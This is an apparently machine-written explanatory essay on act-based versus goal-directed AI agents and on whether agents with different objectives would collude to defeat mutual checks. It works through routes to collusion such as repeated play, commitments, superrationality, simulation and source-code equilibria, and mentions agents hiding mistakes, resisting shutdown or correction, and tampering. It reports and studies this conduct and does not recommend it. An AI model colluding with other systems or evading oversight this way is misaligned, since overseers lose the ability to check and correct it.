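# Act-based and goal-directed agents: when AI systems with different objectives would collude

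## Systems made of parts with different objectives

In AI safety research, an act-based agent is an AI system that chooses each action by how well it meets the user's short-term preferences, for example by how much the user would approve of it. A goal-directed agent chooses actions for their effect on an outcome that it pursues over a long period. The distinction is particularly relevant to systems that contain several agents with different objectives, so that one agent checks or corrects another. A longstanding objection to these designs is that capable agents would collude and stop checking each other. Whether they would may depend on whether they are act-based or goal-directed.

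### How a model gets its objective

In most of modern machine learning, a developer chooses an objective, which is a rule that turns behaviour into a number, and searches a large family of candidate programs for one that scores well. These programs are called policies, and each maps what it observes to what it does. The search usually starts from some policy, works out which small changes to its internal numbers would improve the score, makes them, and repeats this many times. The developer chooses the objective and the training material but doesn't write the resulting behaviour line by line.

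When a policy acts over many steps, as in a game or a long piece of office work, the score tends to arrive in instalments. The number that the policy earns at one step is its reward. One complete attempt at the task is an episode, after which the environment resets and the next attempt starts fresh. To get a single number out of a stream of rewards, developers add them up, and they usually count later rewards for less. The discount factor, for which the usual symbols are δ and γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that says how much a payoff one step later counts against the same payoff now. A policy that earns rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on then has a discounted return of

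r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + δ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor δ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. With δ = 0.99 it counts for about 90%, and with δ = 0 only the present step counts. So even if the task and rewards stay the same, changing δ can change whether the best policy gives something up now to gain later or never finds that trade worth making.

In *On heterogeneous objectives*, an undated post on the website Arbital, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discusses why designers can't train every part of a system for what they really care about. Nobody can give feedback on that in a form that will train a machine learning system, and Christiano points out that this already holds for many simple problems. Designers can instead find scores for pieces of the job. The resulting system has heterogeneous objectives, meaning that its parts are optimised for different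 scores and there is no overall score that they all serve, although the programmers still have an overall aim in mind.

One of Christiano's two examples is the generative adversarial network, a method for producing artificial images or other data that resemble a collection of real ones. It consists of two networks. The generator takes random numbers z and turns them into a sample G(z). The discriminator looks at a sample x and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x came from the real collection. In the standard version, training adjusts D to raise the quantity

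E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

and adjusts G to lower it, where E stands for an average over many samples. The discriminator thus scores well by telling real from fake, and the generator by getting its fakes past the discriminator. If both searches succeeded completely, the generator would draw samples from exactly the distribution that produced the real data, and the discriminator could do no better than answer one half every time. Real networks don't get that far. Christiano's best description of what an actual one does is that it produces samples that it can't distinguish from the training data, which only restates the game. He doubts that a better understanding would ever turn up a simple overall objective behind it.

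Christiano's more familiar example is a self-driving car with separate components for vision, control and route planning, each optimised for something different. Its developers had no precise definition of good driving, which was implicit in how they optimised the components. Christiano says that engineers also build operating systems and search engines without knowing what the whole system is optimised for, and that when they use formal methods at all, they certify particular properties, mainly those that rule out catastrophic failure. This is his answer to the objection that people should know what a machine is optimised for before they trust it. He also has a reason specific to research for considering systems made of parts. Much work on controlling AI consists of reductions, which are arguments of the form "if we could solve this hard problem in AI, we could build a safe system from the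 solution". A reduction normally uses the assumed capability several times, in different ways, so if the capability is optimisation, the resulting system contains several optimisers.

### One AI or several

Christiano wrote the post to dispute a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the early 2000s that advanced AI is dangerous by default. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know how to reach a goal safely with one AI shouldn't imagine that using two or more will make it safe. He also said that anyone who understood which computations give the right answer wouldn't need to picture them spread over "multiple imaginary people".

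The argument behind the remark is older. In 2004 Mark Waser proposed on a mailing list that four friendly AIs be run in close contact, so that if one adopted a change that turned out to be catastrophic, the other three could outvote it. Yudkowsky (2004), in *One or more AIs??*, replied with a letter he had sent the year before to Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. The letter describes a messenger whose body has several parts that can fail on the road. If there are three parts and each fails one time in ten, a single messenger gets through 73% of the time, and at least one of two separate messengers arrives 93% of the time. Merging the two into one messenger with a spare of every part raises this to 97%, because the same part has to fail twice to stop it. On this account, people trust groups because human beings can't merge. AI systems might be able to, and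 then "one mind" and "many minds" would be two descriptions of the same machinery, and getting it to care about people would take the same work under either description.

That is a good argument against Waser, because his four AIs share an aim and a single AI with built-in redundancy could gain whatever they gain by voting. It is weaker when the parts have different objectives. In that case, the designer splits the system up because there is no single score on which to train a merged version.

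Christiano makes a related point about the phrase "imaginary people". He says that distributing a computation over several people just means optimising different parts of a system for different objectives. Computer scientists often talk about an optimisation process as if it were a person, because people are good at thinking about people, and everyone involved knows this is a figure of speech. His answer to why he doesn't simply describe the whole thing as a single AI system is "We did." An analyst looks at the parts of that system separately because they are optimised for different objectives.

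This answers the objection that the design rests on a confusion about minds, but it doesn't show that the design is safe. The figure of speech may be accurate, since a search for high-scoring policies could produce parts that plan, communicate and bargain much as people do. In an example from Yudkowsky's letter, one AI cares only about paperclips and another only about staples, and they would rather divide the solar system than fight over it, leaving nothing for humanity. His later *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* makes the general claim more strongly: "Any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent", even when a designer believes he is playing them off against each other.

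Christiano takes this version seriously, calling collusion "probably the most theoretically principled reason to be skeptical" of designs with several optimisers. He illustrates it with a game in which two agents, each rewarded for stopping the other from stealing cookies, keep finding ways for both to steal. His test for any safety technique is whether it would still work if the search succeeded and every part scored extremely well on its objective. If parts that good would always find a way to cooperate, a designer who optimises one part for X and another for Y should expect a system that pursues some mixture of X and Y, not the third thing the designer wanted.

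Whether AI systems would collude matters because many promising approaches to safe AI rely on a lack of cooperation between systems, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Their examples include adversarial training, where one model searches for inputs on which another fails, and using AI systems to help people oversee other AI systems. Drexler is more hopeful and argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that designers can readily create conditions that make collusion difficult.

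### What counts as collusion

The Cooperative AI Foundation's page *Collusion* defines collusion as "undesired cooperation", which leaves open whose desires count. For a system built from parts, the natural answer is the designer's. Collusion is then coordination between agents that serves their own objectives and defeats the purpose for which the designer combined them.

In economics and law, "collusion" has an older, narrower meaning. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes the usual definition as several actors coordinating to depart from rules or norms for an advantage at the expense of others, and Hammond and colleagues add that the cooperation is generally secret. The classic case is firms fixing prices. With software, though, it can be hard to find an intention or an agreement. Hammond and colleagues cite the German petrol market, where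 many stations adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017 onwards. Investigators found that adoption raised margins by 28% in places with two competing stations. Hammond and colleagues take the findings as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their prices so as to collude, which would not require any agreement between the programs.

Researchers who want to measure collusion therefore tend to look at results. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) defines collusion by the payoffs agents receive, whatever they intended. Transcripts alone would be a poor guide. In one test environment described in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), agents colluded without being instructed to, and they put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

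Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, tie the measure to the designer's purpose. They write F for the score that the designer wants the whole group to maximise, x* for what the group does when all goes as intended, and x′ for what it does when a coalition of two or more agents departs from that. The coalition counts as collusive, to degree Δ, if

F(x*) − F(x′) ≥ Δ, with Δ greater than 0.

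Nobody can guarantee a perfect x* in practice, so Nakamura and colleagues use as their baseline what the agents produce under the same rules without collusion. The formula alone doesn't define collusion, because two agents that are merely bad at their jobs would also lower F. Their verbal definition adds that the agents in the coalition coordinate to steer the system away from the designer's objective.

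Coordination is harmless in itself and is usually the point of having several agents. Nakamura and colleagues print two messages from a simulated classroom, both sent between two agents over the same private channel. The messages involve the same amount of planning, but only the second works against the group's task. In the first, an agent says it will take a high-priority poster task that suits its skills, and suggests that its partner choose something else so that they don't duplicate work. In the second, an agent whose prompt favoured the coalition proposes that the two of them nudge their classmates towards the posters, avoid the heavy work themselves and play a prank on the teacher.

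A shared blind spot can also easily be mistaken for collusion. Suppose a developer builds one program to write code and another to review it, both from the same underlying model, and that model never learned to recognise a certain kind of security hole. The writer produces the hole and the reviewer passes it. The check fails as it would if the two had conspired, but neither program acted for the other's sake, and the reviewer would have passed the same hole in a stranger's code. Hammond and colleagues list such correlated failures separately from collusion, and they note that two agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause, without any message between them. The remedies also differ. A reviewer built from a different model might well catch the hole, but using a different model would not protect against a writer and a reviewer that both stood to gain from letting the hole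 through.

Collusion can be hard to distinguish from a shared blind spot when two agents are built from the same model. Each might reason that the other will choose as it does, and cooperate on that basis without communicating. Hammond and colleagues discuss this kind of reasoning among similar agents. If it defeated the designer's purpose, it would be collusion, because each agent would be acting on an expectation about the other, which a shared blind spot does not involve.

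Christiano broadly accepts the objection when several goal-directed agents have conflicting long-term goals. He thinks a designer shouldn't count on such agents to do anything except pursue some combination of those goals. He thinks the worry about collusion is weakest when the designer directs all optimisation at an immediate objective, which is a score that depends only on the present action.

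## What makes an agent act-based or goal-directed

Christiano introduced "act-based" as a common name for three designs he had been working on, and he credits the word to Yudkowsky. An approval-directed agent takes the action the user would most approve of. An imitation learner takes the action the user would tell it to take. A narrow value learner infers the user's preferences from what she says and does, then takes the action she would prefer. All three serve what the user wants from the next stretch of work, whatever her larger purposes for it.

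### Three designs and one request

The approval-directed agent has the most exact definition. In *Approval directed agents* Christiano imagines a person called Hugh and a machine called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give to each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Writing a for an action, Arthur picks the a that maximises

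E[Hugh's rating of a]

A goal-directed agent has some measure U of how well things turn out, and picks the a that maximises

E[U(everything that follows) | a]

Arthur predicts the answer Hugh would give, on a scale from 0 to 1, after perhaps a few hours of thought. Hugh doesn't need to be present, so he can oversee many Arthurs.

Arthur only compares the ratings Hugh would give to the actions now available. A machine that maximises the total approval it collects over a year would instead be goal-directed. It would have a reason to do something today that Hugh would rate poorly, such as hiding a mistake, if this brought in better ratings later.

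Christiano's *Ambitious vs narrow value learning* mentions a user who wants an appointment for Tuesday and doesn't want to inconvenience anyone. Suppose the colleague she needs to see is free only at three o'clock, when the user has a weekly call with her team. An approval-directed assistant would predict how she would rate booking over the call, moving the call and asking her first, and would choose the option with the highest rating, which is probably asking. An imitation learner would do what she would have told it to do, judging by similar past weeks, so it would move the call if she had always done that. A narrow value learner would infer that she wants the meeting on Tuesday with little inconvenience to anybody, and might propose something she hadn't thought of, such as ending the call fifteen minutes early.

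A goal-directed assistant would treat the request as a means to a longer-term goal. If its goal were to make her career go as well as possible over ten years, it might decide that this colleague wastes her time and let the appointment fall through. If it expected her to switch it off next month, it would have a reason to prevent that, because her career would then go on without its help. The goal could still be a good one. Christiano describes an "ambitious" value learner, which learns what a person wants over the very long term. It could keep pursuing her goals after her death, and over months and years it might choose very different subgoals than she would.

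### How narrow a preference has to be

Christiano uses the example of a machine choosing a chess move to show the range of preferences a user can have. The user might think that castling looks best. She might also want to keep her bishop, win the game, have people respect her research team for building a winning machine, and live a fulfilling life. She might even have preferences about the steps of thought that lead to a move, such as which line of play the machine should examine next.

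A machine that follows a user's preference about castling in chess is act-based, and one that plans how to give her a fulfilling life is goal-directed. Christiano can't say where the line falls between these cases, writing that it is "not entirely clear what the key difference is". He also doesn't know how broad a preference can be before errors in learning it become dangerous, or how broad a preference a machine can learn at all.

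Part of the difficulty is that these preferences depend on each other, since castling looks best to her because she wants to win. A comment on Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that uses a neural network to suggest moves and then searches through possible continuations. (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's scheme for training increasingly strong AI systems under the oversight of people and earlier systems.) AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the move the network suggests before any search, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it chooses after a lot of search. More precisely, according to a reply, the value of a move after enough reflection is just the probability of winning once it has been made.

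If a judge rates chess moves by how likely they are to lead to victory, an act-based agent that picks the highest-rated move can play exactly as a goal-directed agent that pursues victory would. The rating of a present action can account for all its future effects, provided the judge has looked that far ahead. The two agents differ when the judge's rating doesn't match the outcome. If a sacrifice wins by force twenty moves later and the judge can't see it, only the goal-directed agent makes the sacrifice. If tampering with the clock would also win the game, the goal-directed agent has a reason to tamper unless its goal rules that out. The act-based agent has no such reason, because the judge would rate tampering badly.

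### Four properties that come apart

People may call an agent act-based because it has a short time horizon, deals with a narrow subject, has no explicit goal, or depends on the user's judgement. A system can have one of these properties without the others.

An ordinary chess program has a narrow subject matter, but it has an explicit goal, plans many moves ahead and doesn't rely on human judgement. Rohin Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* uses "narrow" for subject matter, and takes narrow value learning to mean producing the behaviour people want in a limited domain, without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances. A trading program that maximises its profit over the next second has a very short horizon and an explicit goal. An imitation learner has no explicit goal beyond matching a person, but that person may be following a ten-year plan. To predict what she will do in a situation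 unlike any in the training data, the imitator probably has to plan in a similar way, and it may take on her long horizon as a result.

An act-based agent can also carry out a long plan. Suppose a town council asks one to build a tram line. Over six years it commissions surveys, buys land and hires contractors. It takes each step because the council would approve of it, and the council approves because the steps lead to a tram line. The long-term goal belongs to the council. If the council loses interest in the third year, the agent has no reason to keep building, hide an overspend or make cancellation expensive, whereas an agent that pursued the tram line for its own sake would have reason to do all three.

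The phrase "short-term preferences" has caused a lot of confusion, much of it in the comments on Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). That post considers whether people with AI help could gain as much influence over the long-run future as an AI with its own goals. Christiano gave "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" as an example of a short-term preference. Wei Dai replied that this was far broader than a preference about an appointment on Tuesday. He suspected that the vagueness let Christiano rely on very narrow preferences when arguing that the agents were safe, and on much broader ones when arguing that they could compete.

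Issa Rice then listed six ways a preference might be short or long, including how far into the future it reaches, whether the agent evaluates the next action or optimises towards a goal, how much the person has reflected, and how far the agent searches. Christiano answered that he meant "short" only in the senses of time and evaluating the next action. He also meant the preferences a person would have on reflection, not the ones she would state today. Abram Demski objected that an agent with a short horizon would conclude that people want junk food, since their reasons for avoiding it lie in the future. Christiano replied that the preferences concern what happens in the near future, but people rank those events partly by their later consequences.

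That resolves the junk food problem, but it also moves "act-based" some way from its original meaning. According to Wei Dai's list, the term used to describe a simpler machine that tries to do the kind of thing a person would do. Most people now use it for an AI that satisfies someone's short-term preferences on reflection, which he no longer finds particularly "act-based". He has a point, since an agent that spends years gathering influence for its user will look much like one that gathers influence for itself. The difference is that the act-based agent stops when the user would, on reflection, want it to stop.

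### Why small errors might do little harm

Christiano's main argument for act-based agents is that they can work with a poor understanding of the user. Even a machine with a very vague idea of people could guess that they wouldn't approve of, order or prefer an action that killed them. He compares the possible interpretations of human preferences to a landscape with a huge crater of "good enough" behaviour around the right answer. An agent that lands anywhere in the crater will get details wrong, but it will still ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating her, and her answers will gradually bring it closer to the right behaviour.

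In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano imagines that Hugh, the human overseer, feels apathetic and barely looks at proposals before rating them. Arthur, the agent, then does careless work. People soon notice, unless Hugh has also been approving actions that conceal the problem. A similar mistake in a long-term goal is more serious, because an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from people who would correct it.

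Yudkowsky objects that a machine learning from human choices might infer that people take, and approve of, whatever action maximises expected utility. To apply this to a new case, the machine has to supply its own version of people's values, prior beliefs and reasoning about what would happen if they acted otherwise. If its versions differ from the human ones, the action it expects people to approve of might kill them.

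Christiano was unconvinced, because a prediction that people would approve of such an action would be wrong, and absurdly so to a human. He thinks the dispute depends on how hard it is for a machine to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain, and that it is easy to predict that people generally won't endorse actions that kill them. He seems right about plainly dangerous actions. But a user may not notice the danger of other actions when rating them, and in those cases even a perfect prediction of her rating doesn't help.

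Ryan Carey, commenting on the same argument, pointed out that it matters how the agent uses its model of the user. If the agent samples from the things people do, a small error in the model will still leave it taking ordinary actions, which are mostly harmless. If it searches for the action with the highest predicted rating, it will tend to find actions that it has overrated. Suppose Hugh would rate all the available actions equally, and Arthur's estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors. Arthur will on average overrate the best-looking of 100 actions by about 2.5 standard deviations, and the best-looking of a million by about 4.9.

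Carey mentions quantilising as an alternative. A quantiliser considers actions that a person might take, ranks them by predicted rating and picks at random from the top fraction q. If a person would take a disastrous action with probability p, the quantiliser takes one with probability at most p/q. With p at one in a million and q at 1%, the limit is one in ten thousand. The drawback is that the quantiliser rarely does much better than a person would on a very good day.

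The robustness argument is therefore stronger for an imitation learner that samples than for an approval-directed agent that searches hard among unfamiliar actions. Christiano proposes applying approval inside the approval-directed agent as well. Arthur would carry out each step of reasoning because Hugh would approve of that step, and Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for mistakes in his own ratings. Approval can't guide every step, since estimating Hugh's approval itself takes computation, so at the lowest level the program just follows its instructions. Christiano thinks the most important open question is probably whether anyone can realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it.

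Issa Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects several doubts about act-based agents. An agent that maximises approval is still maximising something, and might try to trick its overseer. The best way to predict the overseer might also involve creating reasoners inside the agent that have their own goals and could eventually overpower the rest of it. One reply, which Rice attributes to Christiano, is that an approval-directed agent searches over individual actions, not sequences. A ten-step deception would then happen only if each step earned high approval by itself. MONA, a training method that rewards each step separately, is based on the same idea. Rice adds that this reply seems to depend on what counts as one action. If "help me stay in control" is a single action, it can include a lot of planning. Training an agent on single actions also doesn't guarantee that it will think only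 about single actions.

The appeal to reflection creates a further problem. Wei Dai notes that an agent might correctly learn that its user currently wants to be able to correct it, but still resist correction because it is wrong about what she would want on reflection. Christiano expects an agent that understands people reasonably well to be right about this on average. But corrigibility seemed to tolerate errors in the agent's understanding because anyone can guess what a user would say about being killed or manipulated. It is harder to guess what she would say after a long deliberation that nobody has carried out.

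### The cost of relying on the user

According to Christiano, all act-based designs share the drawback that the agents have only as much foresight as their users. Arthur acts only on what looks good both to itself and to Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits what it does. If Arthur finds a brilliant chess move that Hugh wouldn't appreciate even after long thought, Arthur won't play it. The system can act wisely only if its users are roughly as intelligent as their machines.

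Christiano thinks this is less demanding than it sounds. It may be enough if a person can evaluate, in a few days, a decision that the machine makes in seconds. That person can get help from other act-based agents or delegate the judgement to people they trust. Hugh could also rate very small parts of Arthur's reasoning. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second, and Hugh would have approved each one after careful thought, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh. Christiano intends the arrangement to last only until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable.

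Hugh also has to rate actions in a way that discourages excessive risk. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a rating of 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Christiano suggests that Hugh either mark down actions that were risky given what Arthur knew, or give a very bad rating for crossing a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty for needless caution.

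Wei Dai worries that act-based agents would have to compete with fully autonomous AI systems, including some that began as act-based agents and became autonomous because their owners were careless. He thinks dependence on humans would probably be a significant weakness in at least one crucial area. Christiano doesn't see why an approval-directed agent would be at a serious disadvantage against one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and he thinks developers could tolerate spending up to about 1% extra on oversight. He does expect an imitation learner to be at a disadvantage by default.

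Speed is one possible weakness of act-based agents. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of driverless vehicles, which have no time to consult a human controller when they make split-second decisions to avoid accidents. An approval-directed vehicle wouldn't have to ask, because it could act on a prediction of what its owner would approve of.

Faster prediction wouldn't make up for a user's poor judgement, as Wei Dai argues in the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*. An agent that respects the user's strategic mistakes will do worse than one that understands the user's goals and plans how to achieve them, especially if other AI systems are ready to exploit human error. Christiano can reply that the agent should serve the preferences the user would have on reflection, which would leave out many of the mistakes. But then the agent has to predict the results of that reflection,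 and the robustness argument is weaker for those predictions.

### Genies and later classifications

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divides advanced AI systems into oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next one; and sovereigns, which act in the world on their own to pursue long-range aims. Act-based agents are closest to genies. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that a genie gets its short-term objectives by asking people, while an act-based agent gets them by predicting what people would say if asked.

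Christiano then described a "pseudo-genie", which consults a person with only a small probability whenever the original genie would do so, and otherwise acts on its prediction of the person's answer. He argued that the pseudo-genie would fail catastrophically only if the original genie would, or if a prediction were inaccurate. It would also save a great deal of human effort, because people might need help from other AI systems to answer a genie's questions, and those systems would have questions of their own.

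Yudkowsky mostly accepted the claim about catastrophic failure but expected the predictions to go wrong at the most critical moments. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into and a machine can't. The first nine contain red balls, so the machine predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white ones. The person finds this an absurd mistake, though it was a reasonable guess from the machine's data. Yudkowsky saw such cases as the reason to keep consulting people. He thought it might be far easier to build a cautious genie, which avoids unnecessary side effects and reports the large effects it expects, than a machine that predicts human judgement this well.

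Christiano worries less about wrong predictions of people in general, because he thinks the resulting failures don't look malignant. The agent does something unwanted for a while, but it doesn't start working intelligently towards an alien goal. That is reassuring when people can notice the error and undo the action, but much less so when a single wrong action can't be undone.

More recent papers classify AI systems differently. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts bounded services, which plan, forecast or verify inside human control loops, with integrated agents, which take over more of the control. The two differ in how much they depend on human judgement, regardless of time horizon. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* contrasts agents trained to pursue a goal with a proposed "Scientist AI", which developers would train to explain events and estimate their probability.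 This design is further from a goal-directed agent than an act-based agent is, because an act-based agent still chooses actions in the world.

It is also uncertain how well today's systems fit either description. A goal-directed agent has to keep an aim over a long period, and *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) argues that agents built on language models are poorly suited to this. Even with external memory and tools, they remain stateless, partly random and sensitive to wording, so they may lack continuity and consistency. The paper calls for measuring these properties before, during and after deployment. A system with low scores could still be goal-directed, because an aim written in a notes file can pass from one run of a model to the next even if the model keeps no memory between runs.

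## Why agents with conflicting long-term goals would come to terms

Christiano's cookie game, from his Arbital post on heterogeneous objectives, is a small model of a system whose parts should check each other. Each of two agents follows a policy that maximises its discounted sum of future rewards. Every day each agent has a chance to steal a cookie, and a successful theft gives the thief a reward of 1. The other agent can stop the theft, in which case it gets 1 and the would-be thief loses 2.

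A designer who wanted to protect the cookies might be satisfied with these payoffs. Suppose the agents play for a single day, and each decides whether to steal and whether to stop a theft without knowing the other's choices. An agent gets 1 for stopping a thief and nothing for tolerating one, so each should be ready to stop the other. An agent that expects this won't steal, because it would lose 2. Both agents finish the day with 0, and the cookies are safe.

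Both agents would have done better, with 1 each, if both had stolen and neither had interfered. But an agent that tolerates the other's theft risks losing 2, because the other can steal a cookie itself, stop the first agent's theft, and collect 2. This is close to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each is better off defecting, whatever the other does. In the cookie game, the designer wants to prevent the agents from cooperating.

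### Playing every day

Now let the same agents meet every day with no fixed end. Each one steals and tolerates the other's theft until the other betrays it by stopping one. After that it never steals again and stops every theft it can. An agent that keeps to this arrangement earns 1 a day, which is worth

1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ)

An agent that betrays the other gets 2 on the day of the betrayal and 0 on every later day. Tolerance yields 1 every day, which is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total, so it is at least as good as betrayal when δ is at least 1/2. With δ = 0.9, tolerance is worth 10 and betrayal is worth 2. With δ = 0, tolerance is worth only today's 1, so the agent betrays. The threat to guard all the cookies after a betrayal is believable because once both agents are doing so, neither can gain by stealing.

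The threshold would be about the same if the agents took turns during the day instead of moving simultaneously. The last agent able to interfere would already have its own cookie, so it would still be choosing between 1 more cookie now and all its future thefts.

The δ required for tolerance depends on how severe the punishment is. Game theorists call the rule above a grim trigger. Christiano mentions tit for tat, a milder rule under which a player copies the other's last move. If the agents stopped stealing for only two days after a betrayal, tolerance would need 1 + δ + δ² ≥ 2, or a δ of at least about 0.62. A one-day punishment would never deter an agent that discounts the future at all, because the agent would gain an extra 1 today and lose 1 tomorrow.

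Cooperation fails if both agents know which day is the last. On day 30 of 30 there are no later days to protect, so both agents guard the cookies. They both know this on day 29, so betraying each other that day can't make day 30 any worse, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) gives the corresponding result for the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a finite number of rounds, the only equilibrium in which players would carry out their threats is defection in every round. With infinitely many rounds there are many such equilibria, including one in which a tit-for-tat player and a grim-trigger player always cooperate.

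The agents have to know when the end will come, though. Suppose the designer switches them off at random, and each day there is a probability q that they will still be running tomorrow. An agent that doesn't discount the future has reason to value tomorrow's cookie at q times today's, so q takes the place of δ. The arrangement would break down only if the designer made a shutdown more likely than not every day.

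Patient agents could also settle on very unequal terms. Under the folk theorem of repeated games, as summarised in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007), sufficiently patient players can sustain any combination of average payoffs that the game allows and that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. In the cookie game, an agent can always secure 0 by not stealing. So one agent might steal every day and let the other steal only every tenth day. The second agent would need a δ of about 0.93 to accept this, because it has less to lose by betraying the other. The theorem doesn't determine which arrangement the agents would reach, or whether they would reach one at all, since guarding the cookies forever is also an equilibrium.

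### Routes that don't need a second day

The first route Christiano describes is a binding commitment, and repeated play is the second. Suppose each agent can credibly commit to the rule "I will stop your thefts if and only if you stop mine." Then both will steal and neither will interfere. Each gets 1 instead of 0, so each has a strong reason to make the commitment and to look for a way to make it believable, as people do with contracts and deposits.

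Suppose the designer rules out commitments and lets the agents meet only once. If they can see each other's reasoning, an agent might change its own beliefs or policy so that it would tolerate a theft, and the other could see that the change was genuine. A human negotiator who has convinced himself that he can't go below a certain price has a similar advantage. Christiano notes that this requires agents to deliberately distort their own beliefs or policies, which many kinds of minds couldn't do.

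Agents that can't see each other's reasoning may still be able to communicate. Christiano thinks communication could have the same effect as seeing each other's reasoning, as long as lying takes some extra mental work, since an agent could then gain by becoming what it claims to be. Removing the official channel wouldn't necessarily stop them from communicating, because agents that observe each other at all can use those observations as signals.

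The next route depends on whether the agents choose between actions or between policies. One kind of agent chooses the action that will earn the most, given what the other agent does. Another chooses the policy that would be best to have, given that others may predict or share it. Suppose two copies of one program play the cookie game once. If both guard the cookies, each gets 0. If both steal and both interfere, each loses 2 and gains 1, for a total of −1. If both steal and neither interferes, each gets 1. A process that compares these policies by their results will choose the third, even though either copy could gain by deviating alone.

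Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace this kind of reasoning to Anatol Rapoport's work in the 1960s and to Douglas Hofstadter, who called it "superrationality". They add that Hofstadter's version, in which knowing that the other player thinks similarly is enough reason to cooperate, is controversial. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) avoids part of the dispute by looking at the people who design the policies. A designer choosing a policy in advance can have good reason to choose one that cooperates with similar opponents, whatever a player ought to do against its own copy.

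Christiano's last route involves simulation. If an agent treats simple explanations of its observations as more likely, and the other agent can simulate it, the first agent may have to consider that it could be inside the simulation and that its choice there will affect how the real agents treat each other. Christiano only sketches this possibility, but *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) works out a related case exactly. Before two players act, they see a simulation of themselves playing the same game with probability p. The simulated players also see a deeper simulation with probability p, and so on. The deepest simulation finishes first, so the players see a series of earlier rounds before they move.

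This is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game with discounting. A player can't tell whether its round is real or simulated, and the real round is number n + 1 in the series with probability (1 − p)pⁿ. These probabilities are the weights of a discounted sum, with p in place of δ. Two agents that meet only once could therefore tolerate each other's thefts if p were at least 1/2, even if neither cared about the future.

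Christiano doesn't know whether there are further routes. He worries less about any particular route than about a design that depends on having closed them all. He compares such a design to a machine that wants a cookie but can't quite jump high enough to reach it. To be sure the cookie is safe, the designer has to think of every tactic the machine might try.

### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied visible reasoning most precisely in program games, where each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before acting. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) describes how Moshe Tennenholtz used this idea in 2004 to get cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy and defects otherwise. In the cookie game, this program would steal and tolerate when facing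 a copy, and guard the cookies when facing any other program. A player facing this program gets 1 by submitting the same program and at most 0 by submitting a different one. Neither player gains by changing programs, so the pair is an equilibrium, and this doesn't depend on a discount factor.

Barasz and colleagues, including Christiano and Yudkowsky, call this program CliqueBot and point out that it is brittle, because two versions written slightly differently will defect against each other. They propose FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. If the proof system only proves true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so no opponent can exploit it.

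When two FairBots meet, the outcome is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so it seems they could consistently both cooperate or both defect. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates and B the statement that the second does. If there is a proof of A, the second program finds it and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, a proof of B would make A true. So a proof of "A and B" would make "A and B" true, and this implication is itself provable in the proof system from the two programs' code.

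Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, applies to this situation. If a sufficiently strong proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Here S is "A and B", so the proof exists, both programs find it, and they cooperate. They still cooperate if they are written in different programming languages, and often if they use different systems of logic. They also cooperate when the length of the proofs is limited, as long as the limit is high enough.

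FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could exploit that program by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the program that always cooperates. Two such programs could tolerate each other's thefts while exploiting any agent that cooperated unconditionally.

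Agents can get similar results without proving theorems. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its simulated action. When the program plays itself, each simulation may start another, but the chain eventually ends with a copy that cooperates outright, and every copy above it then cooperates too. With ε = 0.05, the chain has 20 links on average, and an agent that always betrayed the program would exploit it one time in twenty. The program is easy to write and works against opponents whose code is hard to interpret. A simple extension to three players fails if ε is below 1/2. Each copy simulates each of the other two players with probability 1 − ε, so it starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, which is more than one, and the number of simulations keeps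 growing.

Barasz and colleagues ask whether these results imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate when they meet once, and they answer "no, not yet". In their setting, agents exchange source code with perfect reliability, and the computations could be impossibly long. Real agents would usually know much less about each other.

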